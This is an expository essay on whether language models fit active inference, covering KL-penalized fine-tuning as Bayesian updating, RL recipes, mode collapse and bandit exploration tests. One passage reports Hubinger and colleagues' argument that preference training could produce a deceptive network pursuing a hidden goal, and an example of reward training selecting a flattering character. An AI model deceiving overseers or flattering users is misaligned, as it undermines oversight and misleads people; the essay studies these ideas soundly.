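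If we draw the boundary around the network alone, the chatbot's own earlier words are also sensory input. Kulveit and colleagues do this when they say that a model's output becomes part of its sensory state. This makes the loop look very fast, because every token returns at once. But a model that reads only its own words gets no new information about the router. Putting the context inside the boundary gives a better measure of the loop, because it leaves only the user's messages as sensory states. Even this division depends on the software, because a base model would go on to write the user's reply if the software didn't stop it after its own turn.

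A tool-using agent gets much better feedback on its actions. A coding agent might write a function, run a test and find that the test fails. It can then reduce the prediction error in either of the two ways active inference describes, by revising its belief about the code or by editing the code until the test gives the expected result. *Active Inference for Physical AI Agents* (2026) treats a closed perception-action loop as the property that separates physical agents from "offline" AI, but a coding agent has such a loop without having a body.

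The agent also selects some of its own data, for example by deciding what to search for. Under the definition Pezzulo, Nuzzi and colleagues use, it gathers information actively while it runs, though most of its training was passive. Its findings last only as long as its context and saved files, unless a developer later trains a model on the record.

In a lineage, the effects of earlier outputs shape later weights, so a lineage comes closer to an organism in that respect. Whether it is a single system is less clear. Kulveit and colleagues require successive models to be similar enough for later ones to identify with earlier ones. But a developer may start the next model from random weights, change its architecture and filter machine-written text out of the corpus. The main connection between the models is then the company that makes them. A variety of wheat also changes from year to year according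 to how earlier crops performed, but only because farmers choose which seed to keep.

### Does the label say anything?

The free-energy principle is so broad that calling a language model an active inference agent may add little to what we know about it. The textbook *Active Inference: The Free Energy Principle in Mind, Brain, and Behavior* describes all living organisms as engaging in active inference "in virtue of their existence". As Kiverstein and colleagues note, the principle's mathematics also fits swinging pendulums and the Watt governor, which uses spinning weights to regulate a steam engine's speed. When two linked pendulums synchronize, a physicist can describe each as inferring the hidden state of the other.

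Friston defends "as if" descriptions in *The Physics of 'As If'*. He argues that saying a brain behaves "as if" it made inferences expresses a mathematical equivalence, which can be interpreted in more than one way. An astronomer can describe the moon's movement exactly by treating the moon as a sphere with a position and a velocity, although someone who wants to land there needs to know about the craters. Similarly, he holds that the activity of large groups of neurons can be exactly described as inference at a suitable scale.

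The objection is that the description is uninformative, but this reply only addresses whether it is false. If a description applies equally to pendulums and language models, we can't use it to tell which of them chooses what to do. Answering that question requires detail that the description leaves out.

Kiverstein and colleagues distinguish "mere" from "adaptive" active inference. In the mere version, an observer can describe a system as updating beliefs, but the system can't actively change its relation to its environment. In the adaptive version, the system selects actions according to the free energy it expects them to produce. Ramstead and colleagues likewise treat an organism's generative model as a control system for selecting policies that keep the organism within its normal bounds. Some critics doubt that even the adaptive version captures living agency, partly because an organism's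 history can change how it works in ways the mathematics may not represent.

Kulveit and colleagues show that a language model has outputs that could serve as active states and inputs that could serve as sensory states. A pendulum also has counterparts to both, so this does not establish that the model is an active inference agent in the informative sense. That would also require evidence that the model selects its outputs for their expected consequences.

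### Telling the two apart

Suppose an agent is trying to repair a program and can use command A or command B. In similar logs, people type A 90% of the time. On this machine, though, A works 20% of the time and B works 80% of the time, and the agent has enough evidence in its context to know this. Its prior preference gives a probability of 0.95 to a repaired program and 0.05 to a broken one. If neither command would teach it anything new, the expected free energy G is just the average surprise of the outcome under that preference:

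G(A) = −0.2 ln 0.95 − 0.8 ln 0.05 = 2.41 nats

G(B) = −0.8 ln 0.95 − 0.2 ln 0.05 = 0.64 nats

An active inference agent would choose B and succeed 80% of the time. A model that sampled commands at the rate people type them would succeed 26% of the time (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8).

But people also notice when a command keeps failing, so a model that accurately predicts a competent programmer would also switch to B. The test therefore needs a case in which the person being imitated would persist with A, such as a log that clearly belongs to a beginner following an outdated manual. If the model still switched to B, prediction of that person's behavior couldn't explain the switch.

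The agent might still have learned B as a habit, through rewards in earlier training. Researchers could check by changing the machine so that A works better and giving the agent evidence of the change. An agent that chooses by consequences should switch back to A without further training. Psychologists use a similar method with rats. If a rat stops pressing a lever once the food has lost its value, it was pressing to get the food and not only out of habit.

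Behaviour alone may not show whether a chatbot is a passive predictor or an agent. Post-training teaches chatbots to write as a competent assistant would, and a perfect predictor of such an assistant would also choose commands that work. Researchers would then have to look inside the model. If it compares the likely results of commands A and B before choosing, altering its internal prediction for B should change its choice. If it only reproduces what assistants usually type, the alteration should have little effect.

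Another test would secretly replace the results of an agent's commands with plausible results recorded in someone else's session, so that its commands no longer affected what it saw. Di Paolo and colleagues write that active inference agents model themselves as the cause of changes in their sensory states. Such an agent should notice that its commands no longer affect the results, and might try an unusual command to check. A model that only continued the transcript would carry on for as long as the results looked normal. The mismatch would have to be subtle, because even a passive predictor can detect text that doesn't belong together. For example, researchers could use search results that fit the topic but don't reflect refinements to the query.

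Neither test would satisfy enactivists, who ask whether the system's existence depends on what it does. A model's weights stay the same whether its answers are good or bad. A company may retire a model that performs poorly, but then the company does the regulating. Clark suggests it would be a real change if a machine made predictions about its own survival, protected its hardware and secured its own power. He sees nothing in the situation of current systems that would push them in this direction, though he doesn't think such a machine is obviously impossible.

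## Does fine-tuning give a predictor preferences?

Fine-tuning with a reward gives a predictor something like a preference, though at first only over its own outputs. If the training also penalises departures from the base model, its ideal result is a Bayesian update in which the base model is the prior and the reward acts as evidence. This makes post-training closer to active inference than pretraining is. But it doesn't settle whether the model has acquired goals, because a system can also produce goal-directed text by predicting what someone with goals would write.

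### From reward to posterior

Reinforcement learning scores each output x with a reward r(x). The simplest objective is the average reward, which a model maximises by always producing the highest-scoring output. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call this distribution collapse. It would happen even if the reward matched human preferences perfectly and the model had tried every possible output, because any probability left on the second-best output lowers the average. Researchers have seen milder versions in translation, summarisation and code generation, where maximising reward made the text less fluent or less varied.

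The usual remedy subtracts a penalty for departing from the base model p₀:

J(π) = E_π[r(x)] − β KL[π ‖ p₀]

Here π is the model in training and β sets the strength of the penalty. Finding the best π takes only a little algebra. Written out as a sum, the objective is

J(π) = Σₓ π(x) [r(x) − β ln(π(x) / p₀(x))]

Since r(x) equals β ln exp(r(x)/β), the reward can move inside the logarithm:

J(π) = −β Σₓ π(x) ln[π(x) / (p₀(x) exp(r(x)/β))]

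The terms p₀(x) exp(r(x)/β) don't add up to 1. Dividing them by their total, Z, turns them into a probability distribution:

π*(x) = p₀(x) exp(r(x)/β) / Z

J(π) = β ln Z − β KL[π ‖ π*]

Z doesn't depend on π, and a KL divergence is never negative, so the objective is highest when π equals π*.

For example, take a base model that can produce three outputs, A, B and C.

| Output | Reward | Base model | β = 1 | β = 0.25 | No penalty |
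|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.6 | 0.28 | 0.002 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 0.3 | 0.38 | 0.052 | 0 |
| C | 2 | 0.1 | 0.34 | 0.946 | 1 |

At β = 1, the formula multiplies the base probabilities by 1, 2.72 and 7.39, then divides the products (0.6, 0.815 and 0.739) by their total, 2.154. The resulting distribution scores 0.77 on the objective. Leaving the base model unchanged would score 0.5, and always producing C would score −0.30, because the penalty of 2.30 exceeds the reward of 2. At β = 0.25, each extra point of reward multiplies an output's odds by 55 instead of 2.72, so C gets nearly all the probability.

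π* is a Bayesian posterior. Subtracting 2 from every reward leaves π* unchanged and, at β = 1, makes exp(r) equal to 0.135 for A, 0.368 for B and 1 for C. These numbers can serve as the probabilities that a judge would accept each output. The base model is then the prior, the judge's acceptance is the evidence, and π* is the distribution of outputs given that the judge accepts.

The objective also has a familiar form. Dividing it by β and reversing the sign gives

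−J/β = KL[π ‖ p₀] − E_π[r(x)/β]

This is complexity minus accuracy, the variational free energy of the earlier sections, with the fine-tuned model as the approximate belief. In the example, the judge would accept 29% of the base model's outputs, so the lowest possible value is 1.23 nats, the surprise of acceptance under the base model. Next-token loss has no approximate belief, so post-training with a KL penalty fits the mathematics of free energy better than pretraining does.

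The connection to brain theory comes partly from Korbak's doctoral supervisors, Christopher Buckley and Anil Seth, who co-wrote the review that derived predictive coding from free energy. Korbak and colleagues place their result within control as inference, a framework that treats choosing an action as inferring which action an agent would have taken, given that it acted well. They describe active inference as a generalisation of this framework, in which an agent minimises its divergence from a distribution that represents desired behaviour.

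Korbak and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning is the wrong framework for fine-tuning language models. Maximising reward without the KL penalty ruins a model, while methods that match a target distribution without reinforcement learning work well. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (Korbak, 2024) shows that reinforcement learning from human feedback is a special case of such matching. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their Bayesian account doesn't explain why reward rises roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence during training, and that it gives little guidance on choosing β.

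There is also a reason not to read too much into the formula. Solving it for the reward gives

r(x) = β ln(π*(x) / p₀(x)) + β ln Z

The 2024 survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* explains that direct preference optimisation, a popular method that doesn't train a separate reward model, relies on this step. But the step works for any fine-tuned model. A model fine-tuned only on weather reports is optimal for a reward that favours weather reports, yet nobody would say it wants to talk about the weather. If every difference from the base model counts as a preference, the preference test from the first section is too easy to pass.

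### Preferences over text and preferences over outcomes

An active inference agent's prior preference is for outcomes, such as a normal body temperature, regardless of how the agent brings them about. The reward in the example raises the probability of particular outputs, regardless of what happens afterward. If a chatbot has a high reward for the sentence "Your computer is fixed", it has a preference for writing that sentence rather than for the computer being fixed.

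The KL objective also lacks the information gain term found in expected free energy, so it favours asking a question only if the answer leads to more reward.

The gap narrows when the environment's replies are part of the sequence. Let the model write a command a, let the machine return a result o, and let the reward depend only on the result. The penalty then applies only to the command, because the machine responds in the same way to the trained model and the base model. The best policy becomes

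π*(a) ∝ p₀(a) exp(E[r(o) | a] / β)

where ∝ means "is proportional to". The average is over the results the command really produces, so the model now favours commands for their consequences.

In the program-repair example from the previous section, people usually type command A, although B works far more often. If the reward is the log probability of each result under the agent's prior preference, the average reward is −2.41 for A and −0.64 for B, which are the expected free energies from that example with the sign reversed. The base model picks B 10% of the time. The trained model picks B 39% of the time at β = 1 and 99% of the time at β = 0.25. The base model acts like a habit that the reward must outweigh, whereas an agent that chose by expected free energy alone would always pick B.

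The formula gives the wrong result if it also reweights the machine's replies. Applying it to whole transcripts at β = 1 gives a distribution in which A is still the more common command, at 73%, and works 83% of the time, compared with 20% on the real machine. Favoring successful transcripts makes A look more reliable than it is, which resembles the self-delusion of the two-box player. A model that learned this distribution would keep typing A and predict that it would usually work. Developers usually avoid this problem by training the model only on its own tokens, as described in the section on passive learning.

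Reinforcement learning can also train a model to predict its environment's replies accurately. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes models that learned, partly in this way, to predict how software environments respond. On records of tasks in a computer terminal, reinforcement learning raised prediction accuracy from 69.9% to 78.3%. Here the reward was for good prediction, whereas Rao and colleagues worried that reward makes a model less faithful to its training data.

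The training also seems to have improved the model's choice of actions. In one task, Postfix, a mail server program, was rejecting messages to unknown recipients. Before the training, the model wrongly predicted the effect of changing the mail routing. Afterwards, it correctly predicted that changing the routing alone would fail because Postfix checks recipients first, and it changed the list of recipients instead. The model appears to have chosen this action for its predicted consequences, but the evidence is its written reasoning, which doesn't always show what produced a choice.

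### Training without the penalty

Many developers of reasoning models have dropped the KL penalty. *DAPO* (2025), a recipe from researchers at ByteDance and Tsinghua University for training a model on maths problems, omits it. The researchers argue that a model learning to write long chains of thought can move far from its starting point, so there is no need to keep it close. *UloRL* (2025), a recipe for even longer outputs, follows *DAPO* in dropping the penalty.

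In DAPO, the model writes 16 answers to each problem. A correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one −1. Training makes each answer more or less likely according to how many standard deviations its score is above or below the group's average. If 4 answers are correct, each correct one gets a weight of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. On problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, the training raised Qwen2.5-32B's accuracy from near 0% to 50%. A simpler version reached 30%. The step-by-step breakdown of the improvement doesn't isolate the effect of removing the penalty.

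Without a penalty, β is zero and the posterior formula no longer applies. Any mixture of correct answers scores equally well under the objective, and so does giving the same correct answer every time. The DAPO team saw a form of collapse in early runs, in which the model's answers to some problems became nearly identical. They traced it partly to a rule that stopped any update from raising a token's probability by more than 20%. A token with a probability of 0.01 could rise only to 0.012, while the rule had no effect on a token at 0.9. Raising the limit to 28% kept the answers more varied.

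However, dropping the penalty doesn't necessarily remove the pull towards the base model. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained Qwen 2.5 3B on maths, chemistry and tool use without a penalty. Reinforcement learning improved scores on the new task and left scores on unrelated tests almost unchanged. Supervised fine-tuning reached similar scores on the new task, but the model lost much more of its earlier ability.

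The difference seems to come from the source of the training text. Reinforcement learning is on-policy, meaning the model learns from outputs it has just sampled. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns from fixed answers, which the base model might almost never have written. Reinforcement learning also penalises wrong answers, so Shenfeld and colleagues compared four methods to separate the effect of this penalty from that of the text's source. Models trained with on-policy methods stayed closer to the base model whether or not the training used wrong answers.

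Shenfeld and colleagues' theoretical explanation also involves a posterior. A filter that samples from the base model and keeps only correct outputs produces the base model's distribution conditioned on success. This posterior has the smallest KL divergence from the base model of any distribution that always succeeds. In the example, if B and C were both correct and A wrong, it would give B a probability of 0.75 and C a probability of 0.25. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, in a simplified setting, reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward converges on this distribution or the nearest one the model can represent. The proof assumes that any mixture of two achievable policies is also achievable, which neural networks don't guarantee.

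The solution closest to the base model can still be far from it, so this result is compatible with DAPO's claim that reasoning models move far from the base model. Conditioning on an event of probability p produces a KL divergence of −ln p. A model that always solves a problem must therefore be at least 0.69 nats from a base model that solves it half the time, and at least 4.6 nats from one that solves it 1% of the time. DAPO's base model, Qwen2.5-32B, started with near-zero accuracy on the AIME. Shenfeld and colleagues worked with much smaller models and say that the behaviour of the largest ones is unknown.

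### A penalty that permits collapse

Korbak and colleagues credit the KL penalty with preserving a model's diversity. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, argue that the penalty often fails to do so even when training works perfectly. They start from the ratio between two outputs in the ideal result:

π*(x₁) / π*(x₂) = [p₀(x₁) / p₀(x₂)] × exp((r(x₁) − r(x₂)) / β)

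Developers commonly set β as low as 0.001. If two outputs start out equally likely but differ by 0.1 in reward, the odds then become e¹⁰⁰ to 1 (about 10⁴³ to 1) in favor of the higher-scoring one. With a penalty this weak, the best-scoring output gets almost all the probability.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) offers a proof that the KL penalty prevents collapse, because the ideal result gives every output of the base model a probability above zero. The proof is correct, but that probability could be as small as 10⁻⁴³, in which case the output would practically never appear. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes collapse to the goal of maximising average reward, which the penalty counteracts but does not remove.

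Equal rewards cause a different kind of narrowness. If two answers are both correct, the exponential equals 1 and their odds stay the same as in the base model, whatever the value of β. A correct solution that the base model rarely writes will therefore stay rare relative to a common one. GX-Chen and colleagues regard this as a flaw and correct it by giving rarer good answers a higher reward. The narrowness is a drawback for anyone who wants varied solutions, but a Bayesian would expect it, since evidence that fits two hypotheses equally well shouldn't change their odds.

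### New abilities or better odds?

If post-training only changes the probabilities of outputs the base model could already produce, anything that looks like a preference in the resulting model must come from behaviour learned in pretraining. Researchers have debated whether post-training is limited in this way, mainly for mathematical reasoning, using pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts.

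The sceptical case rests on a 2025 study by Yue and colleagues. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) reports their finding that reinforcement learning often improved pass@k when k was small, but the base model was often better when k was large. A reweighting account explains this pattern. If a base model solves a problem 2% of the time, it has a 99.4% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. Training that raises its success rate to 90% greatly improves pass@1 but can hardly improve pass@256. The training may also stop the model from producing unusual approaches that would have solved other problems.

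*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) gives another reason why ordinary training tends to stay within the base model's range. When none of the sampled answers to a problem is correct, there is no successful reasoning to reinforce, so the model learns nothing from the hardest problems.

*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026), however, tracked problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts and found that a noticeable share became solvable during training, while other problems stopped being solvable. The total number of solvable problems can therefore stay flat or fall even as the model gains abilities. Still, failing 256 times doesn't prove that the base model couldn't solve a problem. A model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts on average has a 77% chance of failing all 256.

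*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) proposes that training can help a model solve such problems by improving the simple skills that make up longer solutions. For instance, a model that gets each of ten steps right 60% of the time will complete all ten 0.6% of the time. If practice on easier problems raises its accuracy per step to 95%, it will complete all ten 60% of the time.

Studies of models' internals also give mixed evidence. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) concludes that training changed the final output distribution but not the internal representations of arithmetic errors. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) looked for features (patterns of activation) associated with reasoning. A stable core of these features already existed in the base model and grew stronger with training, but 13 others had no detectable role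 early in training and a clear one by the end.

*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a middle position, in which training mostly sharpens what a model can already do but may produce new behaviour near the edge of its competence. Part of the disagreement is about what counts as new. A language model gives some probability to every possible text, so strictly, any fine-tuning only reweights texts the model could already produce. It is more useful to distinguish solutions that a user could have found by sampling the original model a few hundred times from solutions that nobody would have found that way. Reinforcement learning has moved at least some solutions from the second group to the first.

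### What post-training costs in prediction

Training a model to act may make it worse at predicting. Li, Shi and colleagues (2024, *Predicting vs. Acting*) compared base versions of Llama 2 and OLMo with versions trained on human feedback. They measured next-token prediction on nine collections of text, including Wikipedia, recent news and conversations with chatbots. The versions trained on feedback predicted worse on all nine, even on conversations similar to those in their own training.

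On the Bayesian account, we should expect a fine-tuned model to predict unfiltered text less accurately, even if it has forgotten nothing, because it is conditioned on acceptance. If text followed the base probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 in the earlier example, the fine-tuned model's average log loss would be higher than the base model's by 0.27 nats per output at β = 1 and by 3.75 nats at β = 0.25.

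Li and colleagues ran two tests for a deeper loss of predictive ability. They first trained both kinds of model further on the text collections, and the post-trained ones still did worse. They then ignored the probabilities and counted how many wrong words Llama 2 ranked above the right one at the end of a story passage. With post-training, the average rose from 7.6 to 10.0 for the 7-billion-parameter model and from 6.2 to 8.6 for the 70-billion-parameter one. Conditioning can change rankings as well as probabilities, so the second result doesn't prove forgetting. The result after further training is better evidence that some predictive ability had become hard to recover, though Li and colleagues don't claim to have shown that it was gone.

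The post-trained models predicted their own text very well, giving their top choice for the next token an average probability of nearly 0.9, while base models stayed below 0.7. Their answers to the same prompt also overlapped. Li and colleagues collected 100 answers to each of 80 prompts and found that, on average, the most common ten-token phrase for a prompt appeared in 60% of its answers. They suggest that such phrases work as an outline, keeping the model on a path it can predict.

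Li and colleagues argue for a basic trade-off between predicting and acting. A good predictor of other people's text has to preserve all the uncertainty about what they will write next, while an agent needs to know roughly what it will do next. This fits active inference, in which an agent acts to make its predictions come true. But an active inference agent should also predict events it doesn't control, and it doesn't have to lose that ability to act well. An agent could avoid the trade-off if its network had enough capacity both to plan its own sentences and to predict other people's. Li and colleagues expect the trade-off only for a model of fixed capacity, and suggest pairing an agent with a separate predictor.

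The models in this comparison date from 2023 and 2024, and their post-training included more than reinforcement learning. If supervised fine-tuning moves a model further from its base than reinforcement learning does, as Shenfeld and colleagues found, it may account for much of the loss in predictive accuracy. *Qwen-AgentWorld* shows that later training can raise accuracy in a chosen domain, but it doesn't measure the effect on ordinary text.

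### A character or a goal?

There are two explanations for why a fine-tuned chatbot consistently tries to help. Training may have selected a helpful character from the many that the base model could already predict, or it may have given the network itself a goal that didn't come from any character in the training text.

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) develops the first idea. It describes a language model as predicting what a camera would show, where the "camera" is the whole process that collects text from the internet. A prompt is an observation from which the model infers the state of the world that probably produced it. For example, given a prompt saying that Evan Hubinger left the San Francisco Bay Area, a model that has little information about him may infer that he went home to his family, while one trained on the fact that he grew up there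 may infer that there was an earthquake. Under the paper's hypothesis, reinforcement learning with a KL penalty can work like a prompt, by conditioning the predictor on further evidence.

For a chatbot, the evidence is that people rated its replies highly, and the hidden cause is the sort of person who would write such replies. Suppose A, B and C in the example are replies typical of a brusque stranger, an honest expert and a flatterer, and raters like flattery best. Training at β = 0.25 then produces a model that writes as the flatterer 95% of the time. The model might also flatter people in conversations unlike any in its training, because writers who flatter on one subject tend to flatter on others. Developers may not intend this, since a reward model is only a proxy for what people want. In the studies that Korbak and colleagues cite, two annotators agreed on only about 70% of comparisons.

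The preferences can still be real on this account. Hubinger and colleagues say that a pure predictor would never seize resources to make its predictions easier, unless it is predicting an agent who would. A predicted character can choose commands for their consequences and avoid outcomes it dislikes. But the preferences depend on the context. A prompt that makes another character more likely should change them, whereas an animal's preferred temperature doesn't change with what it has just seen or heard.

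Korbak's thesis contains evidence that training a model only to predict text can improve its behaviour considerably. He and his colleagues labelled pretraining text with scores for qualities such as inoffensiveness, and trained models to predict the text given its score. When prompted with a high score, these models behaved better than models pretrained with the other methods the team tried. The score-trained models weren't trained to maximise a reward, so good behaviour alone doesn't show that a model has acquired a goal.

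The case that fine-tuning gives a model new goals is largely theoretical. Hubinger and colleagues argue that, for a network that already models the world, predicting text is a much simpler goal to specify than satisfying human preferences. A network trained to satisfy people might therefore end up with a simpler long-term goal and behave well as a means to it. They call such a network deceptive, and think it less likely to arise from pretraining than from training on human preferences. They also note that reinforcement learning puts more pressure on a model to learn about its own situation, which deception would require. These arguments don't show that existing models have such goals, and Hubinger and colleagues are unsure how well the predictive account describes models trained on human feedback.

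For a short reply, a few nats of divergence can select a character that the base model would have produced once in a hundred attempts. But a reasoning model may write 10,000 tokens. If training shifts each token's distribution by 0.01 nats on average, the total is 100 nats, which corresponds to a probability of about 10⁻⁴⁴ under the base model. Behaviour that unlikely can't reasonably be called already available in the base model.

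The two explanations also predict different patterns of divergence over the course of a reply. Character selection should require large changes early on and small ones later, because the base model should continue in the same voice once the text has established who is writing. If the divergence stayed high through thousands of tokens, that would mean training had added something the base model couldn't supply from context, though it might be a skill instead of a goal. To tell which, researchers could give a trained agent a context that clearly called for a character with different aims. If the agent kept steering towards the outcomes its training had rewarded, and found new ways to reach them when they were blocked, that would be good evidence of a preference that doesn't depend on the character.

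## Do language-model agents seek information as active inference predicts?

Language-model agents can seek information when it helps them succeed, although early models often failed to. Active inference makes the stronger prediction that an agent values information even when it has no use for it. The best-known experiments on language models provide little evidence about this prediction, because in most of them information helps the agent score.

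### Information as part of the score

In the program-repair example, expected free energy was just the average surprise of the outcome under the agent's preferences, because neither command could teach the agent anything. The full formula has another term:

G(π) = −E[KL[q(s|o, π) ‖ q(s|π)]] − E[ln p̃(o)]

Here π is a plan, s the hidden state of the world, o the outcome and p̃ the prior preference. The q's are the agent's beliefs, and both averages are taken over the outcomes it predicts for the plan. The first average is the expected information gain, which measures how much the agent expects the outcome to shift its belief about the hidden state. The second is the expected log preference, which is high when the plan leads to outcomes the agent prefers. Because both averages have a minus sign, G is lowest for plans that are informative and likely to lead to preferred outcomes.

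*Active inference on discrete state-spaces* (2020) notes that the information can be about the current state of the world or the parameters that govern it, such as how often a slot machine pays out. *Decision-Making in Repeated Games* compares the information term to curiosity and describes it as directed exploration, which means choosing an option because it is uncertain. Random exploration just adds noise to the agent's choices.

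Suppose an agent faces two slot-machine arms, one good and one bad, and each is equally likely to be the good one. The good arm wins 90% of the time and the bad arm 10%. The agent can also spend a move reading a cue that says which arm is good. If it pulls an arm and wins, its belief that this arm is good rises from 0.5 to 0.9, an information gain of

0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5) = 0.368 nats

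A loss is equally informative in the other direction. The cue removes all the uncertainty, so it provides ln 2, or 0.693 nats, of information. Suppose the agent's preferences assign a probability of 0.776 to a win, 0.014 to a loss and 0.105 to each of the two possible cue readings. On the log scale, a win is then as far above a cue reading as a loss is below it, so the two first moves have the same expected log preference.

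| First move | Expected information gain | Expected log preference | Expected free energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pull an arm | 0.368 | −2.254 | 1.886 |
| Read the cue | 0.693 | −2.254 | 1.561 |

The agent therefore reads the cue. Pulling the good arm then has an expected free energy of 0.654, compared with 2.254 for reading the cue again, so the agent pulls the good arm.

*Active Inference for Self-Organizing Multi-LLM Systems* (2024) shows that the formula can also be rearranged to include a term for the plan's ambiguity, which is how unpredictable the outcome would be even if the agent knew the hidden state. Ambiguity is 0.325 nats for the arm, because even a good arm sometimes loses, and zero for the cue. This difference accounts for the whole gap between the two moves in the table.

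Researchers usually study this problem in a simulated T-shaped maze, where the reward is in one of two arms and a cue elsewhere shows which one. *Active Inference and Epistemic Value in Graphical Models* describes a strict version in which an agent that enters an arm must stay there. *Making the Environment an Informative Place* reports that a simulated active inference agent read the cue first and then went to the correct arm. After enough trials with the reward in the same place, it stopped reading the cue. An agent that didn't represent its own uncertainty would go straight to an arm and, at least at first, miss the reward half the time.

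### A reward maximiser would look too

An agent that maximizes only expected points would also read the cue if it plans ahead, so reading the cue is not distinctive of active inference. For example, if a win adds 1 point, a loss subtracts 1 point and the agent has two moves, it can expect 0.8 points from reading the cue and then pulling the good arm. If it pulls an arm first, it can expect 0 points from that move. It would then stay after a win or switch after a loss, and win the second move 82% of the time, for an expected 0.64 points.

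*Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs* (Wei, 2024) generalises this comparison. It contrasts the best possible reward maximiser, which anticipates how each observation will change its beliefs and later choices, with a naive planner that chooses as if it would never learn from what it saw. In the two-move game, the naive planner gives the cue no value because it expects to be guessing with or without it. The value of the information is the difference between the two planners' expected results, here 0.8 points.

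Wei points out that standard active inference also plans in the naive way, but adds information gain to the score. He proves a bound on how much reward this approach loses, and interprets the added term as closing the gap between naive and optimal planning. On this view, the term substitutes for working out how the information will be used.

The substitute is imperfect because information gain doesn't depend on what is at stake. If wins and losses were worth ten times as much, the cue would be ten times as useful, but its information gain would still be 0.693 nats. A card revealing the wall colour in the next room would have the same information gain if the agent's model included that colour with two equally likely values. Wei warns that the information term can distract an agent from collecting reward.

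Making the preferences stronger reduces the distraction but doesn't make the agent plan better. According to *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference* (2020), a standard active inference agent with extremely strong preferences maximises reward only one step ahead. A recursive version, which considers how its future beliefs will guide its future choices, can do so over any finite number of steps. Both results assume the agent knows how its actions change the world and infers the hidden state exactly.

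To separate the theories, an experiment needs information that comes too late to use and that an agent must give up expected reward to get. In a slightly modified version of the game, pulling an arm at random is better than reading the cue by 0.2 nats of expected log preference. With two moves left, the cue is still worth reading. With one move left, a reward maximiser pulls an arm, but an agent that minimises expected free energy still reads the cue, because the cue's advantage of 0.325 nats in information gain exceeds the 0.2 nats lost in expected log preference.

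| Agent | Two moves left | One move left |
|---|---|---|
| Looks only at the next reward | Pulls an arm | Pulls an arm |
| Maximises reward and plans ahead | Reads the cue | Pulls an arm |
| Minimises expected free energy | Reads the cue | Reads the cue |
| Imitates people | Does what they would do | Does what they would do |

The last row matters for language models because written instructions and stories often describe people who check before they act. A model could therefore read the cue because people in such texts usually do.

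Researchers also disagree about whether active inference has to include the information term. In *Generalised free energy and active inference*, Parr and Friston (2019) set out the usual argument for expected free energy, which is an argument by contradiction. It holds that a creature that minimises free energy must expect to choose plans that minimise it in the future, because otherwise it would infer and carry out plans that didn't. Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2020), in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*, reply that this doesn't identify which quantity the creature should minimise. They derive what they consider the natural extension of variational free energy to future outcomes, and find that it discourages exploration.

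*Active Inference for Physical AI Agents* derives expected free energy from ordinary variational inference, but only after adding "epistemic priors", which give more probability to informative plans. These priors make the derivation consistent, but they also build much of the curiosity into its assumptions. Kenny does not use expected free energy at all. A language model that ignored useless information would therefore not match the most common form of active inference, but it might still match another.

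### Early models and slot machines

Binz and Schulz (2022), in *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3*, tested the model for directed exploration with the horizon task, which psychologists designed for people. A player sees four results from two slot machines, then makes either one free choice or six. In some games, three of the results come from one machine and one from the other. Trying the less familiar machine gives the player information that can improve later choices, which is useful with six choices but not with one. People choose that machine more often when they have six choices.

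GPT-3 showed no clear sign of directed exploration, which would have made it choose the less familiar machine more often in the longer game. The estimated effect of the longer game on this choice was −0.15, with a standard error of 0.27, so a moderate positive effect is still possible. But GPT-3 also strongly tended to pick the machine it had seen more often, even when it had no reason to. Binz and Schulz suggest that next-word training partly explains this, since a phrase that has just appeared several times in a text is likely to appear again.

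GPT-3 still scored well, so a good total score is poor evidence that a model explores. Its average regret, the shortfall from the best machine's expected reward, was 2.72, compared with 3.24 for people. People lost more at the start of the long games and then improved more, as one would expect if they were giving up early reward to gain information.

The horizon task tests planning more than active inference. *CogBench* (2024), a set of psychological tests for language models that includes the task, treats the games with one free choice as a baseline for pure exploitation. An agent that minimised expected free energy would not purely exploit in these games, because the unfamiliar machine would be more informative even on the last choice. Its behaviour should therefore differ from a reward maximiser's in the baseline games. GPT-3's preference for familiar machines fits neither active inference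 nor reward maximisation.

Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?*, gave models longer games with more options. In the main version, one of five buttons paid out 60% of the time and the other four 40%. The prompt described the game and listed the results so far, and the model chose the next button, usually 100 times per game. The team tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2, varying several features of the prompt:

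- whether it encouraged the model to explore;
- whether it listed every result or gave each button's average and number of presses;
- whether it asked for step-by-step reasoning;
- whether it asked for a single button or a probability for each.

With the plainest prompt, GPT-4 typically settled too early. More than 60% of its 20 games, each 500 rounds long, included a "suffix failure", where the model stops choosing the best button early on and never returns to it. Other setups led to the opposite failure, where the model pressed all the buttons about equally often without narrowing down to the good ones.

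A player who follows a simple greedy rule can settle on a button too early. Suppose the player tries each button once, then always presses the one with the highest average. The best button fails on its first press 40% of the time, and there is an 87% chance that at least one of the others pays on its first press. If both happen, the best button's average stays at zero while another's stays above zero, so the player never presses the best button again. The player abandons the best button in this way in about 35% of games.

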